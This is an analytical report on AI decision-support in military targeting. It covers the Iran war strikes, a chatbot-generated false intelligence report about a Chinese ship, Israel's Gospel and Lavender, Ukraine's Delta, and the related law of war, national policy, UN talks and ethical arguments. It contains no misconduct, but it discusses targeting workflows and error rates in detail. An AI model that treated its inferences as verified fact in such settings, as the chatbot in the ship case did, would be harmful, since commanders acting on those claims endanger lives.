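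The official position has barely changed. In July President Trump said he doubted that anybody would ever be able to say what happened. In September a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and the White House dismissed the body the mission reports to. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to the defence secretary intended to hold back the findings until after the elections, although officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, but that period would not start while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is ongoing. On 22 November, 72news.ru noted that the cause of the strike was still not officially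 known.

### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported on 18 September that an analyst had used a chatbot to produce a false intelligence report that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, which circulated in the US military, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

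In later coverage of the CNN story, Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest from the American special operations headquarters for the Pacific. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice, used AI again to put the findings into the standard format and sent the report out. Commanders treated it like any other report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had supplied its contents, and stopped the operation.

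CNN based its story on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific headquarters has officially confirmed or denied it. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. The chatbot may have been a government tool, though a former official told CNN that those are mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

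The story is credible but comes only from CNN, and some retellings went further than CNN's sources did. Engadget wrote that the military nearly attacked the ship, and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* referred to World War III. CNN's sources described preparations to board a cargo ship, which could have led to a serious confrontation with China.

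The chatbot's mistake entered the process before the stage at which Maven ranks anything. An intelligence report presented it as fact, so a staff that then compared courses of action, with or without software, would have done so for the wrong situation. The standard format probably made this worse by hiding that the central claim was a chatbot's inference. "A chatbot infers centrifuge parts from the manifest" deserves much less trust than "the manifest lists centrifuge parts."

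People caught the error by asking where the claim had come from, but they asked only after aircraft had taken off. The sources told CNN that similar mistakes had happened before and that the services have no common procedure for catching them.

### Gospel and Lavender

The evidence about Israel's software in Gaza comes mostly from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published their accounts in November 2023 and April 2024. According to these officers, Gospel recommended buildings to attack, and Lavender scored individual Palestinians on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Another program, Where's Daddy, alerted officers when a man marked as a target had entered his family's home.

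The speed of this work is not in dispute. Arab News repeats the figure that analysts went from about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. The figure comes from an interview that Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, gave before the war. He was describing the fighting of May 2021 and added that Israeli forces attacked half of the 100. Like the claim about 20 people and 2,000, the figure compares different conditions. A military has more analysts, more surveillance and more reason to look for targets during a war than in a quiet year, so only part of the increase is due to the software.

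The six officers who described Lavender said that in the first weeks of the war the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to check that the target was a man. They also said the military knew that about 10% of those marked had little or no connection to an armed group.

The 10% error rate reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred names. If the check covered 300, the true rate could have been between 7% and 14%, or about 2,600 to 5,200 of the 37,000 people marked. This range does not account for errors in the check itself, since the reviewers relied on the military's own intelligence to decide who was a militant. It also does not show how many people the military attacked by mistake, because the military did not attack everyone the system marked.

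The Israeli military rejected much of this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law. It was more open about Gospel, which it described in 2023 as a system that produces targets quickly and gives the analyst a recommendation. The stated aim was for the recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. A match is weak evidence of accuracy unless the analyst identifies the target before seeing the recommendation.

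The two sides disagree about what Lavender was and, more importantly, about whether analysts properly reviewed each target. A rule requiring that review is no evidence that it happened in October 2023, when commanders wanted many targets quickly. The anonymous officers could have exaggerated or described only one unit's practice. The software's logs, which the military has not published, would probably settle the question because they should record when a name appeared on a reviewer's screen and when the reviewer approved it.

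Israeli forces also reportedly used a program called Fire Factory. According to press accounts from 2023, it calculates munitions for approved targets, assigns the targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. This is close to the allocation work that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software does well. Planners can catch its mistakes more easily than Lavender's, because it is easier to check whether a bomb fits an aircraft than whether a stranger belongs to an armed group.

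### Delta and other Ukrainian tools

Ukraine's Delta is a digital map that shows units along the front what drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers have found. Volunteers and the defence ministry developed it before the full-scale Russian invasion, and Ukraine has since linked it to software that recognises vehicles and other equipment in video. Yuriy Myronenko, a former deputy defence minister, told the BBC that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month. Arab News quotes him saying that it helps to "identify targets and put them on a map".

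That is about 70 streams an hour, day and night, which would take many trained people to watch. The work also suits the software better than Lavender's task does. A tank is visible in the video, so an operator can check the same few seconds to see whether the software mistook a tractor for it, whereas an operator who gets a name with a score has no such picture to check. Mistakes in Ukraine may also endanger fewer civilians when the drones are filming a front line that most residents have left, though not every town near the fighting has largely emptied.

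Artillery units use other programs. The best known, GIS Arta, takes the position of a target and offers it to guns in range. Journalists often compare it to a taxi app. Palantir also works in Ukraine, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, claimed in 2023 that the company was responsible for most of the targeting there. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and Palantir had an interest in making the claim.

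The Ukrainian accounts contain few complaints about hasty approval, but that does not show that Ukrainian reviewers are more careful than Israeli ones. Most public information about Delta comes from officials of a country that depends on foreign support and is proud of its software, while most public information about Lavender comes from officers who objected to how the military used it. A fair comparison would require at least knowing how often Ukraine's software misidentifies equipment and how many of the marks it places on the map lead to a strike, and officials have released neither figure. Russia also uses AI for data processing and target selection, according to Arab News, but even less is known about its record.

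### Targets or responses to the enemy

Most of these programs suggested what to attack. None of the public accounts shows software ranking responses to an enemy move the way RAID or the DASH tools did.

| Case | What the software reportedly did | Did it suggest targets? | Did it rank responses to enemy moves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, Iran | Combined intelligence, generated targets and put them in order of priority | Yes | No public evidence |
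| Claude, Iran | Assessed intelligence, identified targets, simulated battles | Reportedly | Possibly, if staffs used the simulations to compare plans |
| Chatbot, Chinese ship | Misidentified the cargo and formatted the report | No, but its false claim made the ship one | No |
| Gospel and Lavender, Gaza | Recommended buildings; scored people | Yes, though the military disputes this for Lavender | No public evidence |
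| Fire Factory, Gaza | Matched approved targets with munitions, aircraft and times | No | No, it chose the means and timing of an attack |
| Delta and video analysis, Ukraine | Recognised equipment and marked it on a map | Yes | No public evidence |

Maven ranks targets by priority. A target list for the strait would contain the six launchers and perhaps the headquarters in the neighbouring country. It could not include jamming the radar or rerouting the ships, because every entry is something to attack. A commander who works from such a list has already chosen to strike, or is likely to drift into striking.

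A target list also needs less prediction than ranking responses. Software can order the launchers by range and by how many ships they threaten without estimating whether the surviving crews will fire. To compare the strike with jamming, it needs that estimate, which is much harder to make. This may be why armies adopted target software first.

The lack of reports about ranking may partly reflect secrecy, so it is only weak evidence that nobody used such software. Reporters can learn about a wrong target from the ruined building and the victims' relatives, but the record of a badly ranked course of action stays on a classified network. The Pentagon has said that it wants such planning tools, including Thunderforge, and the Wall Street Journal's mention of simulated battles suggests that staffs had begun to experiment. But there are no wartime results to compare with those from Las Vegas or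 from RAID's simulated city.

In the Iran war, the Pentagon reported progress mainly in numbers of targets hit, according to 72news.ru. Iran responded by attacking American bases in the region, and the United States has acknowledged 23 service members killed and more than 850 wounded. Military staffs may well have predicted those attacks, with or without software. A list of Iranian sites ranked by importance would not have helped them do so, because the ranking would have been the same whether Iran was about to negotiate or to fire, unless someone had included that prediction in the scores.

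## What the laws of war and military policy ask of the human

The law of war requires more than the procedure Admiral Cooper promised, in which humans make the final decision. The people who plan and approve an attack must find out certain facts and weigh them, whether or not a program helps. Three duties matter most for decision-support systems: distinction (attacking only military targets), proportionality (avoiding excessive civilian harm) and precautions (taking feasible care beforehand).

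Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out these three duties most fully. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but the core of all three duties binds them as customary law, the rules that states treat as obligatory without a treaty. The Protocol addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* also places the duties on people, not weapons. A commander may therefore use a program to help carry out a duty, but cannot transfer the duty to it.

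### Distinction

A commander may attack only enemy fighters, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. When there is doubt, the Protocol requires the attacker to treat a person as a civilian and a house or school as a civilian object.

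Software can help a great deal with the facts. It can compare this morning's image of the fishing village with last month's, detect new tyre tracks leading to a shed, and list who else uses the shed. Applying the legal test can still require judgement. Suppose the village's only fuel pump serves fishing boats all week but filled two launcher trucks on Tuesday. A program can count the visits, but the treaty doesn't specify how many military customers make a pump a target. An officer has to decide whether the pump makes an "effective" contribution and what its loss would achieve now.

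A lawful target can also become unlawful after the software has recommended it. Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), makes this point about autonomous weapons in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. A fighter may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon but before it fires, and the law then protects him. A ranked target list has the same weakness if hours pass before the strike. People can check again in the meantime, but only if they have current information about the targets.

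Confidence scores make doubt look more precise than it is. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes a scenario in which a partner's software recommends one of seven targets with a confidence of 0.94, and the commander has 90 seconds to decide. The score may cover only whether a vehicle is a launcher, not whether its crew has surrendered or a family is asleep beside it. The law sets no confidence percentage that settles doubt about a target. If all seven targets scored 0.94, and the scores were accurate and independent, there would be a 35% chance that at least one was wrong. The risk a commander might reasonably accept also depends on what would be bombed by mistake, so a 6% chance of error might be acceptable if the mistake would be bombing a plywood decoy, but not if it would be bombing a bus.

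### Proportionality

An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under the Protocol, this harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. The Protocol allows some civilian deaths and sets no fixed limit on them. The test is based on what the attacker expected, so a strike that kills nobody can still be unlawful.

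Applying the rule takes two predictions and a comparison. Suppose a launcher stands beside a house where five people live. At night all five are home, and a bomb on the launcher would kill each with probability 0.4, so the expected number of deaths is two. In mid-morning only one person is usually home, so the expected number is 0.4. Software can do this calculation, and with good data it can probably do it better than a tired officer.

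Predicting the military advantage is harder, because the launcher matters only if its crew would use it, which requires predicting human behaviour. Weighing that advantage against the expected deaths is harder still, since no measurement establishes whether two deaths are excessive for one launcher. Under the law, the person who plans or approves the strike makes that value judgement, usually with advice from a military lawyer.

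### Can a program compute proportionality?

People who think proportionality judgments can be at least partly expressed in numbers point to existing military practice. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed approval from Washington for strikes that they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The threshold only determined who had to approve a strike, and a strike below it could still be unlawful, but staffs were already using numerical estimates of civilian deaths.

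A better argument is that every decision implies an exchange rate, even if nobody writes it down. In the example, waiting until mid-morning would save an expected 1.6 lives. If there is a 15% chance that the launcher drives away before then, a commander who strikes at night accepts about 11 expected deaths for each launcher that would have escaped. An officer who sees this figure may decide to wait. A headquarters that records such figures could also notice that one commander accepts 11 deaths for a launcher while another refuses to accept two, which is hard to justify if the circumstances are the same.

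Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), an advocacy organisation's briefing for UN discussions in June, opposes replacing this judgement with statistics and treats proportionality as a qualitative assessment that depends on context. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. A program has to take its weights from somebody, and the lawyer and the commander would probably supply different ones.

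No one can fix a target's military value in advance. The last of six launchers may be worth little if the other five are gone, or a great deal if it alone can close the strait. Developers could instead train a program on past approvals, but it would learn past mistakes too, and each new approval would make the old standard look more normal. Human Rights Watch fears this kind of drift, in which armies gradually accept less protection for civilians without deciding to.

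The disagreement is mostly about whether a number may settle the question of proportionality. Showing a commander "11 expected deaths per launcher" informs the judgement, and it is hard to see why that would be unlawful. A green label reading "proportionate" replaces the judgement with a weight that a developer chose and that the commander cannot discuss with anyone. American doctrine already rules out the label, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid decisions about civilian harm that rest solely on a numeric process.

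### Precautions

The third and most practical duty requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. They must also give effective warning when circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least.

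Software suits several of these tasks, such as searching for a smaller bomb that would still work, recalculating the danger for each hour of the day, or rechecking every target for signs of a school. These tools may also raise the legal standard. A 1996 protocol on mines defines "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances of the time. Since the Minab strike, Maven has been able to look for reasons not to attack a site, so a staff that leaves this function off can hardly claim that checking was impracticable.

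Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker may not create time pressure and then claim that more care was not feasible. A force that chooses to strike 1,000 sites in a day because its software can produce 1,000 targets has created its own shortage of time. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile could still cite lack of time.

The treaties do not state this rule explicitly. A government could reply that the definition of "feasible" covers all the circumstances, including military ones, and that a sudden, overwhelming attack may shorten a war or destroy missiles before anyone fires them. This is a serious reply when the enemy's launchers are about to fire, but a much weaker one for a building that has stood in the same place for ten years. A headquarters could strike the launchers on the first day and wait to strike such buildings until someone had looked at a recent image.

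### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander's decision by the information available at the time, not by whether he turned out to be right. The committee of 2000 proposed the standard of the "reasonable military commander" for weighing military advantage against civilian harm. In 2003, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". The test can be forgiving. The German general Lothar Rendulic devastated the far north of Norway in 1944 because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were pursuing him. In 1948 an American court at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because it judged him by the situation as it had appeared to him.

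A commander who follows a wrong recommendation might use the same defence, and sometimes it should succeed. Commanders routinely rely on reports from pilots and scouts they have never met. But they need a reason to trust the source, and for software that reason is mostly testing. Human Rights Watch warns that armed forces are using AI before anyone can test it reliably, and that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another. If a program was right about 95% of vehicles in a desert, that result gives an officer little reason to rely on it in a crowded port.

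The commander's knowledge matters too. An officer who believed in February 2026 that Maven would warn of outdated intelligence was mistaken, but perhaps understandably. That belief is harder to excuse in an officer who has read about Minab and has not asked whether the new check covers the target at hand. The standard requires reasonable use of the information available, so a commander can also fail it by ignoring software, for example by ordering a strike without looking when the program shows a family beside the launcher.

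The Cove argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet explain how this standard applies when AI has made the recommendation and the software belongs to an ally. In its scenario, the commander has to ask the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" It proposes a script of five questions for the legal officer. The first is whether the evidence identifies a lawful target independently of the AI. Others concern the source of the data, the estimate of civilian harm and Australia's own rules of engagement.

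In the scenario, the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise, which leaves six seconds for each of these questions. The staff would have to answer most of them before the recommendation arrived, for example by refusing to put a target on the list until a second source had confirmed it. The Cove also proposes a second authority for strikes above a set level of risk, and a record of every AI-derived strike that lists the model, its confidence and the checks people made. The record would show a court what the commander knew.

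### National policies in their own words

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must approve most new weapons of this kind before development and again before fielding.

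*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions, which suggests that the 2023 version was still in force then.

| Policy | Its words on the human role | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
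| Britain, Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) | "appropriate human oversight" | AI across defence |
| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | AI across defence |
| Australia, Defence AI policy (March 2026) | Lawfulness, values-based principles, "proportionate controls" | AI across defence |
| Joint statement by 42 states (September 2025) | "meaningful human control" | Autonomous weapons |

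The Cove, which collects these formulas, notes that a separate British policy document also uses "meaningful human control" and that Australia did not join the 42 states.

The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because a ship's crew facing missiles and a staff studying a village for a week should not have to follow the same procedure. But a force can describe almost any arrangement as appropriate, including one in which an officer approves 400 proposals without looking. "Meaningful" is a little more demanding, because it is hard to apply to that officer's control, but it does not specify how many minutes or sources are enough. The effect of either word depends on who has to judge whether control is adequate, and whether that person can stop a system from entering service.

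Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the American directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only advises, such as systems that generate target recommendations or rank courses of action. This is because the directive defines a missile as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. An officer who clicks "approve" when a program proposes a launcher counts as having selected it, however little the officer knew. American forces still have to obey the law of war, and the Pentagon has general principles for all its AI, but the software avoids the special review that an autonomous missile would face.

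The two would close the gap by extending the directive. They want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generated the target, keep readable logs of the software's reasoning, and have operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. Those reviews may be feasible. Checking a thousand targets at each of six stages, at five minutes per check, would take 500 hours. That is ten hours each for 50 reviewers, or 25 hours each for a team of 20, the size for which Maven became famous. For planned strikes, the proposal mainly limits how far a headquarters can cut its staff. The checks would have to be shorter for a target that moves in ten minutes.

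Some writers also want lawyers to review decision-support software under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires states that have joined the Protocol to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but whether a planning program is any of these is disputed. The case for including it is strong when the program affects whom a force attacks. A harder problem is that a vendor may replace the underlying model every few months. The Cove suggests a new review whenever someone updates, retrains or replaces the model, which could delay improvements, including ones that make the software safer.

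### China and the Red Cross

China's most specific public proposal is a working paper it submitted to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in 2022. The proposal would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined by five features: they are lethal, nobody intervenes at any point in their task, nobody can stop them, they kill indiscriminately, and they evolve beyond what people expect. A weapon must have all five to be prohibited, so adding an off switch would exempt it, and very few armies would want a weapon that met the full definition. In a broader paper from 2021, China asked states to keep weapon systems under human control. Neither paper explains how an officer should review a recommendation.

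The ICRC is more demanding. It holds that decision-support software should help people make the judgements the law requires and must not replace them. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Gisel does not want to ban every weapon that uses some automation, and he considers ship defences against missiles relatively low-risk. In a statement to the UN Security Council on 24 November, the ICRC (2026) extended the principle of human control to any "weapon, technology or method of war". That wording is broad enough to cover advisory software, though it does not specify a procedure.

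### Faster adoption in Washington

American policy pushed the military to adopt AI faster in 2026. The Pentagon's AI strategy, *Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance*, dated 9 January, calls for AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to support work from campaign planning to strikes. It also orders officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into AI contracts within 180 days. In June President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

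On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He said in a speech quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* that war was changing faster than "the process to support it". Speeding up that process conflicts with the duty of precautions if it includes checking targets, but not if he means buying drones.

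### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The contract clause led to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company wanted the clause to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. The Pentagon answered that it had no plans for either use, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

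According to The Cove, the government ended Anthropic's federal contract on 27 February, a judge in California issued a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that holds until the court decides the case) on 26 March, and an appeals court in Washington refused an emergency request from the company on 8 April. Neither ruling decided whether the two limits were wise.

The Pentagon has a point about authority, because voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, and a commander needs to know that a tool will stay available throughout an operation. Anthropic's argument about reliability is also relevant to the law, because an attacker has to be able to foresee what a weapon will do. Whoever has the final say, a legal reviewer should want evidence such as a manufacturer's warning that its product is unfit for a purpose. The word "lawful" also restricts use less than it seems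 to. American law does not forbid autonomous weapons as such, so the clause would permit them whenever officials judged that a particular use met the three duties.

Neither exception covered a model that recommends targets for a person to approve. According to the reports about Iran, Claude was doing something close to that the day after the government cut the company off. The dispute over autonomous weapons therefore did not change the rules for advisory software.

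### Two sets of talks at the UN

States discuss military AI in two separate UN forums. One is the informal exchanges on AI in the military domain, which General Assembly resolution 80/58 set up in December 2025 and which took place in Geneva in June 2026. Their scope includes decision support, but informal exchanges cannot create binding rules. At the Geneva exchanges, Human Rights Watch urged states to stop basing targeting decisions on any AI system until they had met conditions such as meaningful human control and traceable outputs.

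A drawback of a complete halt is that it might also stop software that finds the football pitch in a satellite image. Much depends on how states read the words "as the basis for". A state could take them to allow programs that look for reasons to cancel a strike but forbid programs that nominate targets, which would be a sensible place to start.

The other talks concern autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. They ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening formal negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention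 works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. The members agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports, but they are not obliged to make it binding.

Supporters of a treaty could pursue it outside the consensus forum. In October, 163 countries backed a resolution in a committee of the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, and the ICRC wants states to act on it, according to Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026). The treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions were also made outside the consensus forum, without the United States or Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably not include the countries developing most of these weapons, though it might still make using them more embarrassing.

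Even a strong treaty of this kind would probably leave out most of the software that ranks targets or responses. A drone that picks its own target would be illegal or tightly restricted, but a headquarters where officers approve one of a program's targets every 20 seconds would fall outside the treaty because a person approves each strike. Governments would have a reason to add a nominal reviewer to an autonomous system instead of giving real reviewers more time. Negotiators could prevent this by defining human control by what the reviewer knows and can refuse, and by applying the definition to every system that selects targets, whether or not it fires.

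## The arguments about which judgements must stay human

Law and policy leave commanders wide discretion over how much they hand to software, so which judgements must stay human is partly a moral question. Philosophers have mostly debated it for autonomous weapons. Their arguments apply only partly to software that advises, because a person still approves each strike.

### Somebody must answer for a death

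Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead. His argument has this form:

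1. A side may use a method of warfare only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. When a weapon truly chooses its own targets, nobody can fairly answer for its choices: not the programmers, the commander or the weapon.
3. So no side may use such a weapon.

Sparrow supports premise 1 by arguing that a side which kills without anyone being answerable treats its enemies like vermin, and that the dead soldiers' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. One objection is that many deaths in war are nobody's fault, as when a gust carries a shell into a house. Sparrow replies that he is condemning methods that typically leave nobody answerable, such as anti-personnel mines, rather than accidents. This seems a good reply, since it applies the same test to old and new weapons.

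Premise 2 has three parts, which cover the programmers, the commander and the weapon. The programmers may have warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, and they cannot predict what it will learn later, so they are no more responsible for its actions than parents are for those of their grown-up children. A commander is responsible for artillery shells that miss, but Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish her for targets that the weapon chose itself. The weapon cannot be held responsible either, because punishment has to make someone suffer. If engineers built a machine that could suffer, its destruction would matter as a soldier's death does, and sending it into battle in a soldier's place would no longer spare anyone.

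In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) dispute Sparrow's argument about the commander. Sparrow had compared these weapons to child soldiers, who can make choices but cannot fully answer for them. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, plainly answers for the killings they carried out. Similarly, a person who lets a learner drive alone is negligent, even if the learner is almost competent.

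This deals with reckless commanders but not with a careful one whose well-tested weapon still kills the wrong person. For that case, Simpson and Müller borrow the engineering idea of a tolerance level, the reliability a system must reach. Nobody is to blame if a sound bridge collapses in a once-in-300-years flood. A company that sells a malaria drug known to cause occasional hallucinations is responsible for them, but not necessarily to blame. Similarly, a weapon could wrongly kill someone without anybody deserving punishment, although the people who approved and deployed it would still owe the relatives an explanation.

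Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the system does. This removes the unfairness to the commander, who would have volunteered knowing that the system might do something unexpected. But a general who accepts responsibility for everything may have no idea how the software works. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would instead divide responsibility along the chain of command. That fits how armies work, but each person's share could become too small to influence what they do.

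Sparrow also saw that a version of his argument applies to advice. He describes a fighter pilot whose display uses software to interpret radar data and mark other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot chooses to fire, but may have no way to tell when a mark is wrong.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a way to tell when a person in that position is still in control. They set two necessary conditions:

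- **Tracking.** People and software together must respond to the facts and the human moral reasons that matter, so that if these were different, the outcome would be different too.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do, and also that others may justly hold that person to account for its effects.

They illustrate tracking with a program that always told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but did so by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A program in the strait might learn to recognise launchers by their camouflage netting, pass every test, and then mark a fishing boat covered with nets as a launcher. The database entry for the school in Minab failed this condition in a simpler way, because it would have read "Guard facility" whether the building held sailors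 or children.

Tracing can fail even when every person involved is competent. Developers may know the software's limits but assume commanders will allow for them, while commanders accept responsibility but overrate the software. Something like this may have happened before the Minab strike. Staff reportedly expected Maven to warn them about outdated intelligence, while Maven's maker said finding such problems was not its responsibility.

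A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon meets both conditions, so critics could object that the conditions are too easy to meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they are defining control, not good conduct, and such a commander is in control and therefore guilty. They also leave open how reliably a system must respond to the facts, so an army would still have to set that standard.

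### The person killed is owed a human decision

Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have life and death powers over humans. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) quotes him in order to disagree. His thought can be developed as follows:

1. Even an enemy soldier whom it is lawful to kill has a claim to respect as a human being.
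2. Killing can respect that claim only if a person recognises the target as human and decides on the death.
3. A weapon that selects its own targets cannot do this.
4. So such a weapon wrongs the people it kills, even if it never makes a mistake.

*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends this argument to campaigners because it would still hold if the technology improved. It also applies to soldiers, whereas an argument based only on civilian deaths implies that using such weapons against soldiers is acceptable.

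Few people reject premise 1 outright, but Quillette points out that intuitions change when people imagine a friendly robot defending a friendly soldier from an enemy attacker. A supporter of the premise can reply that the attacker still has a claim to respect, but that the soldier's need for protection outweighs it.

The main difficulty is premise 2, because artillery crews and cruise missiles routinely kill people whom nobody has looked at. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, calls the supposed difference between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, note that critics have struggled to say why it matters to a soldier whether a machine or a person kills him. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, supporters of a ban have not agreed on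 a property that all autonomous weapons and no others have, and that always violates dignity.

One reply is that the artillery officer has at least chosen a place and has some reason to think enemy soldiers are there, whereas nobody has chosen the individuals that software picks from a crowd. Supporters of a ban can also accept that the argument condemns mines and some other existing weapons, as Sparrow's argument does.

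One objection to premise 3 is that people do decide, when they write the weapon's criteria. But they decide about a type of person, such as anyone carrying a rifle, and cannot consider whether a particular rifleman is trying to surrender.

Even supporters of a ban disagree about how strong the argument is. In a later article, *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow concedes that the argument's foundations are weaker than critics of these weapons have claimed, but he still thinks they are strong enough to justify a ban. Sharkey (2018) also wants a ban but does not think dignity is the most compelling reason for one. Heyns's strongest language, quoted in ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), was about law enforcement, not war.

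If the dignity argument is sound, it also applies to some advisory software. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds checking that a name belongs to a man has barely recognised him as a human being, so the reviewer's approval of the strike would not satisfy premise 2.

### War produces situations that nobody trained for

1. War keeps producing situations unlike those in a program's training data.
2. A program can fail badly in such situations without any warning.
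3. People cope with them better.
4. So people must judge the unusual situations.

How often premise 1 applies depends on the place. A radar over the open ocean detects few kinds of object, while a camera over a town records almost everything people do.

Wood and colleagues give an example that bears on premise 2. A South Korean company advertises that it trained its Cheongeom anti-tank missile to recognise targets on more than 800,000 images. Played as film, the images would last only 3.7 to 9.3 hours, which is not much for a missile that will kill people, but running time is a poor measure because 800,000 photographs of different vehicles in different weather contain far more variety than nine hours of film of one tank. A buyer should ask how varied the images were and how the missile performed on scenes its developers had not seen.

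Premise 3 is less obvious than it sounds. In the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, people did much worse than the best software on unfamiliar problems, though the software's developers had prepared the data beforehand. But suppose a flood hits the fishing village and the launcher crews use their trucks to carry families to higher ground. A program trained on launchers may still mark the trucks as launchers, while a person watching the video would notice the children on top.

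Delegating the ordinary cases could still be the best policy. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 situations are strange. If software is wrong in 1% of ordinary cases and half of the strange ones, it makes about 20 errors. If officers are wrong in 5% of ordinary cases and a fifth of the strange ones, they make about 53. Giving the ordinary cases to the software and the strange ones to the officers would reduce the total to about 14. But a person or a program must first recognise the strange cases, and a program that misreads the flood may also fail to detect that anything is odd.

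### Commanders who stop judging may lose the ability to judge

1. People learn to judge well by repeatedly deliberating about particular cases.
2. Officers who regularly accept a program's answer stop deliberating.
3. Commanders still need good judgement, because the program will sometimes be wrong, unavailable or unable to answer.
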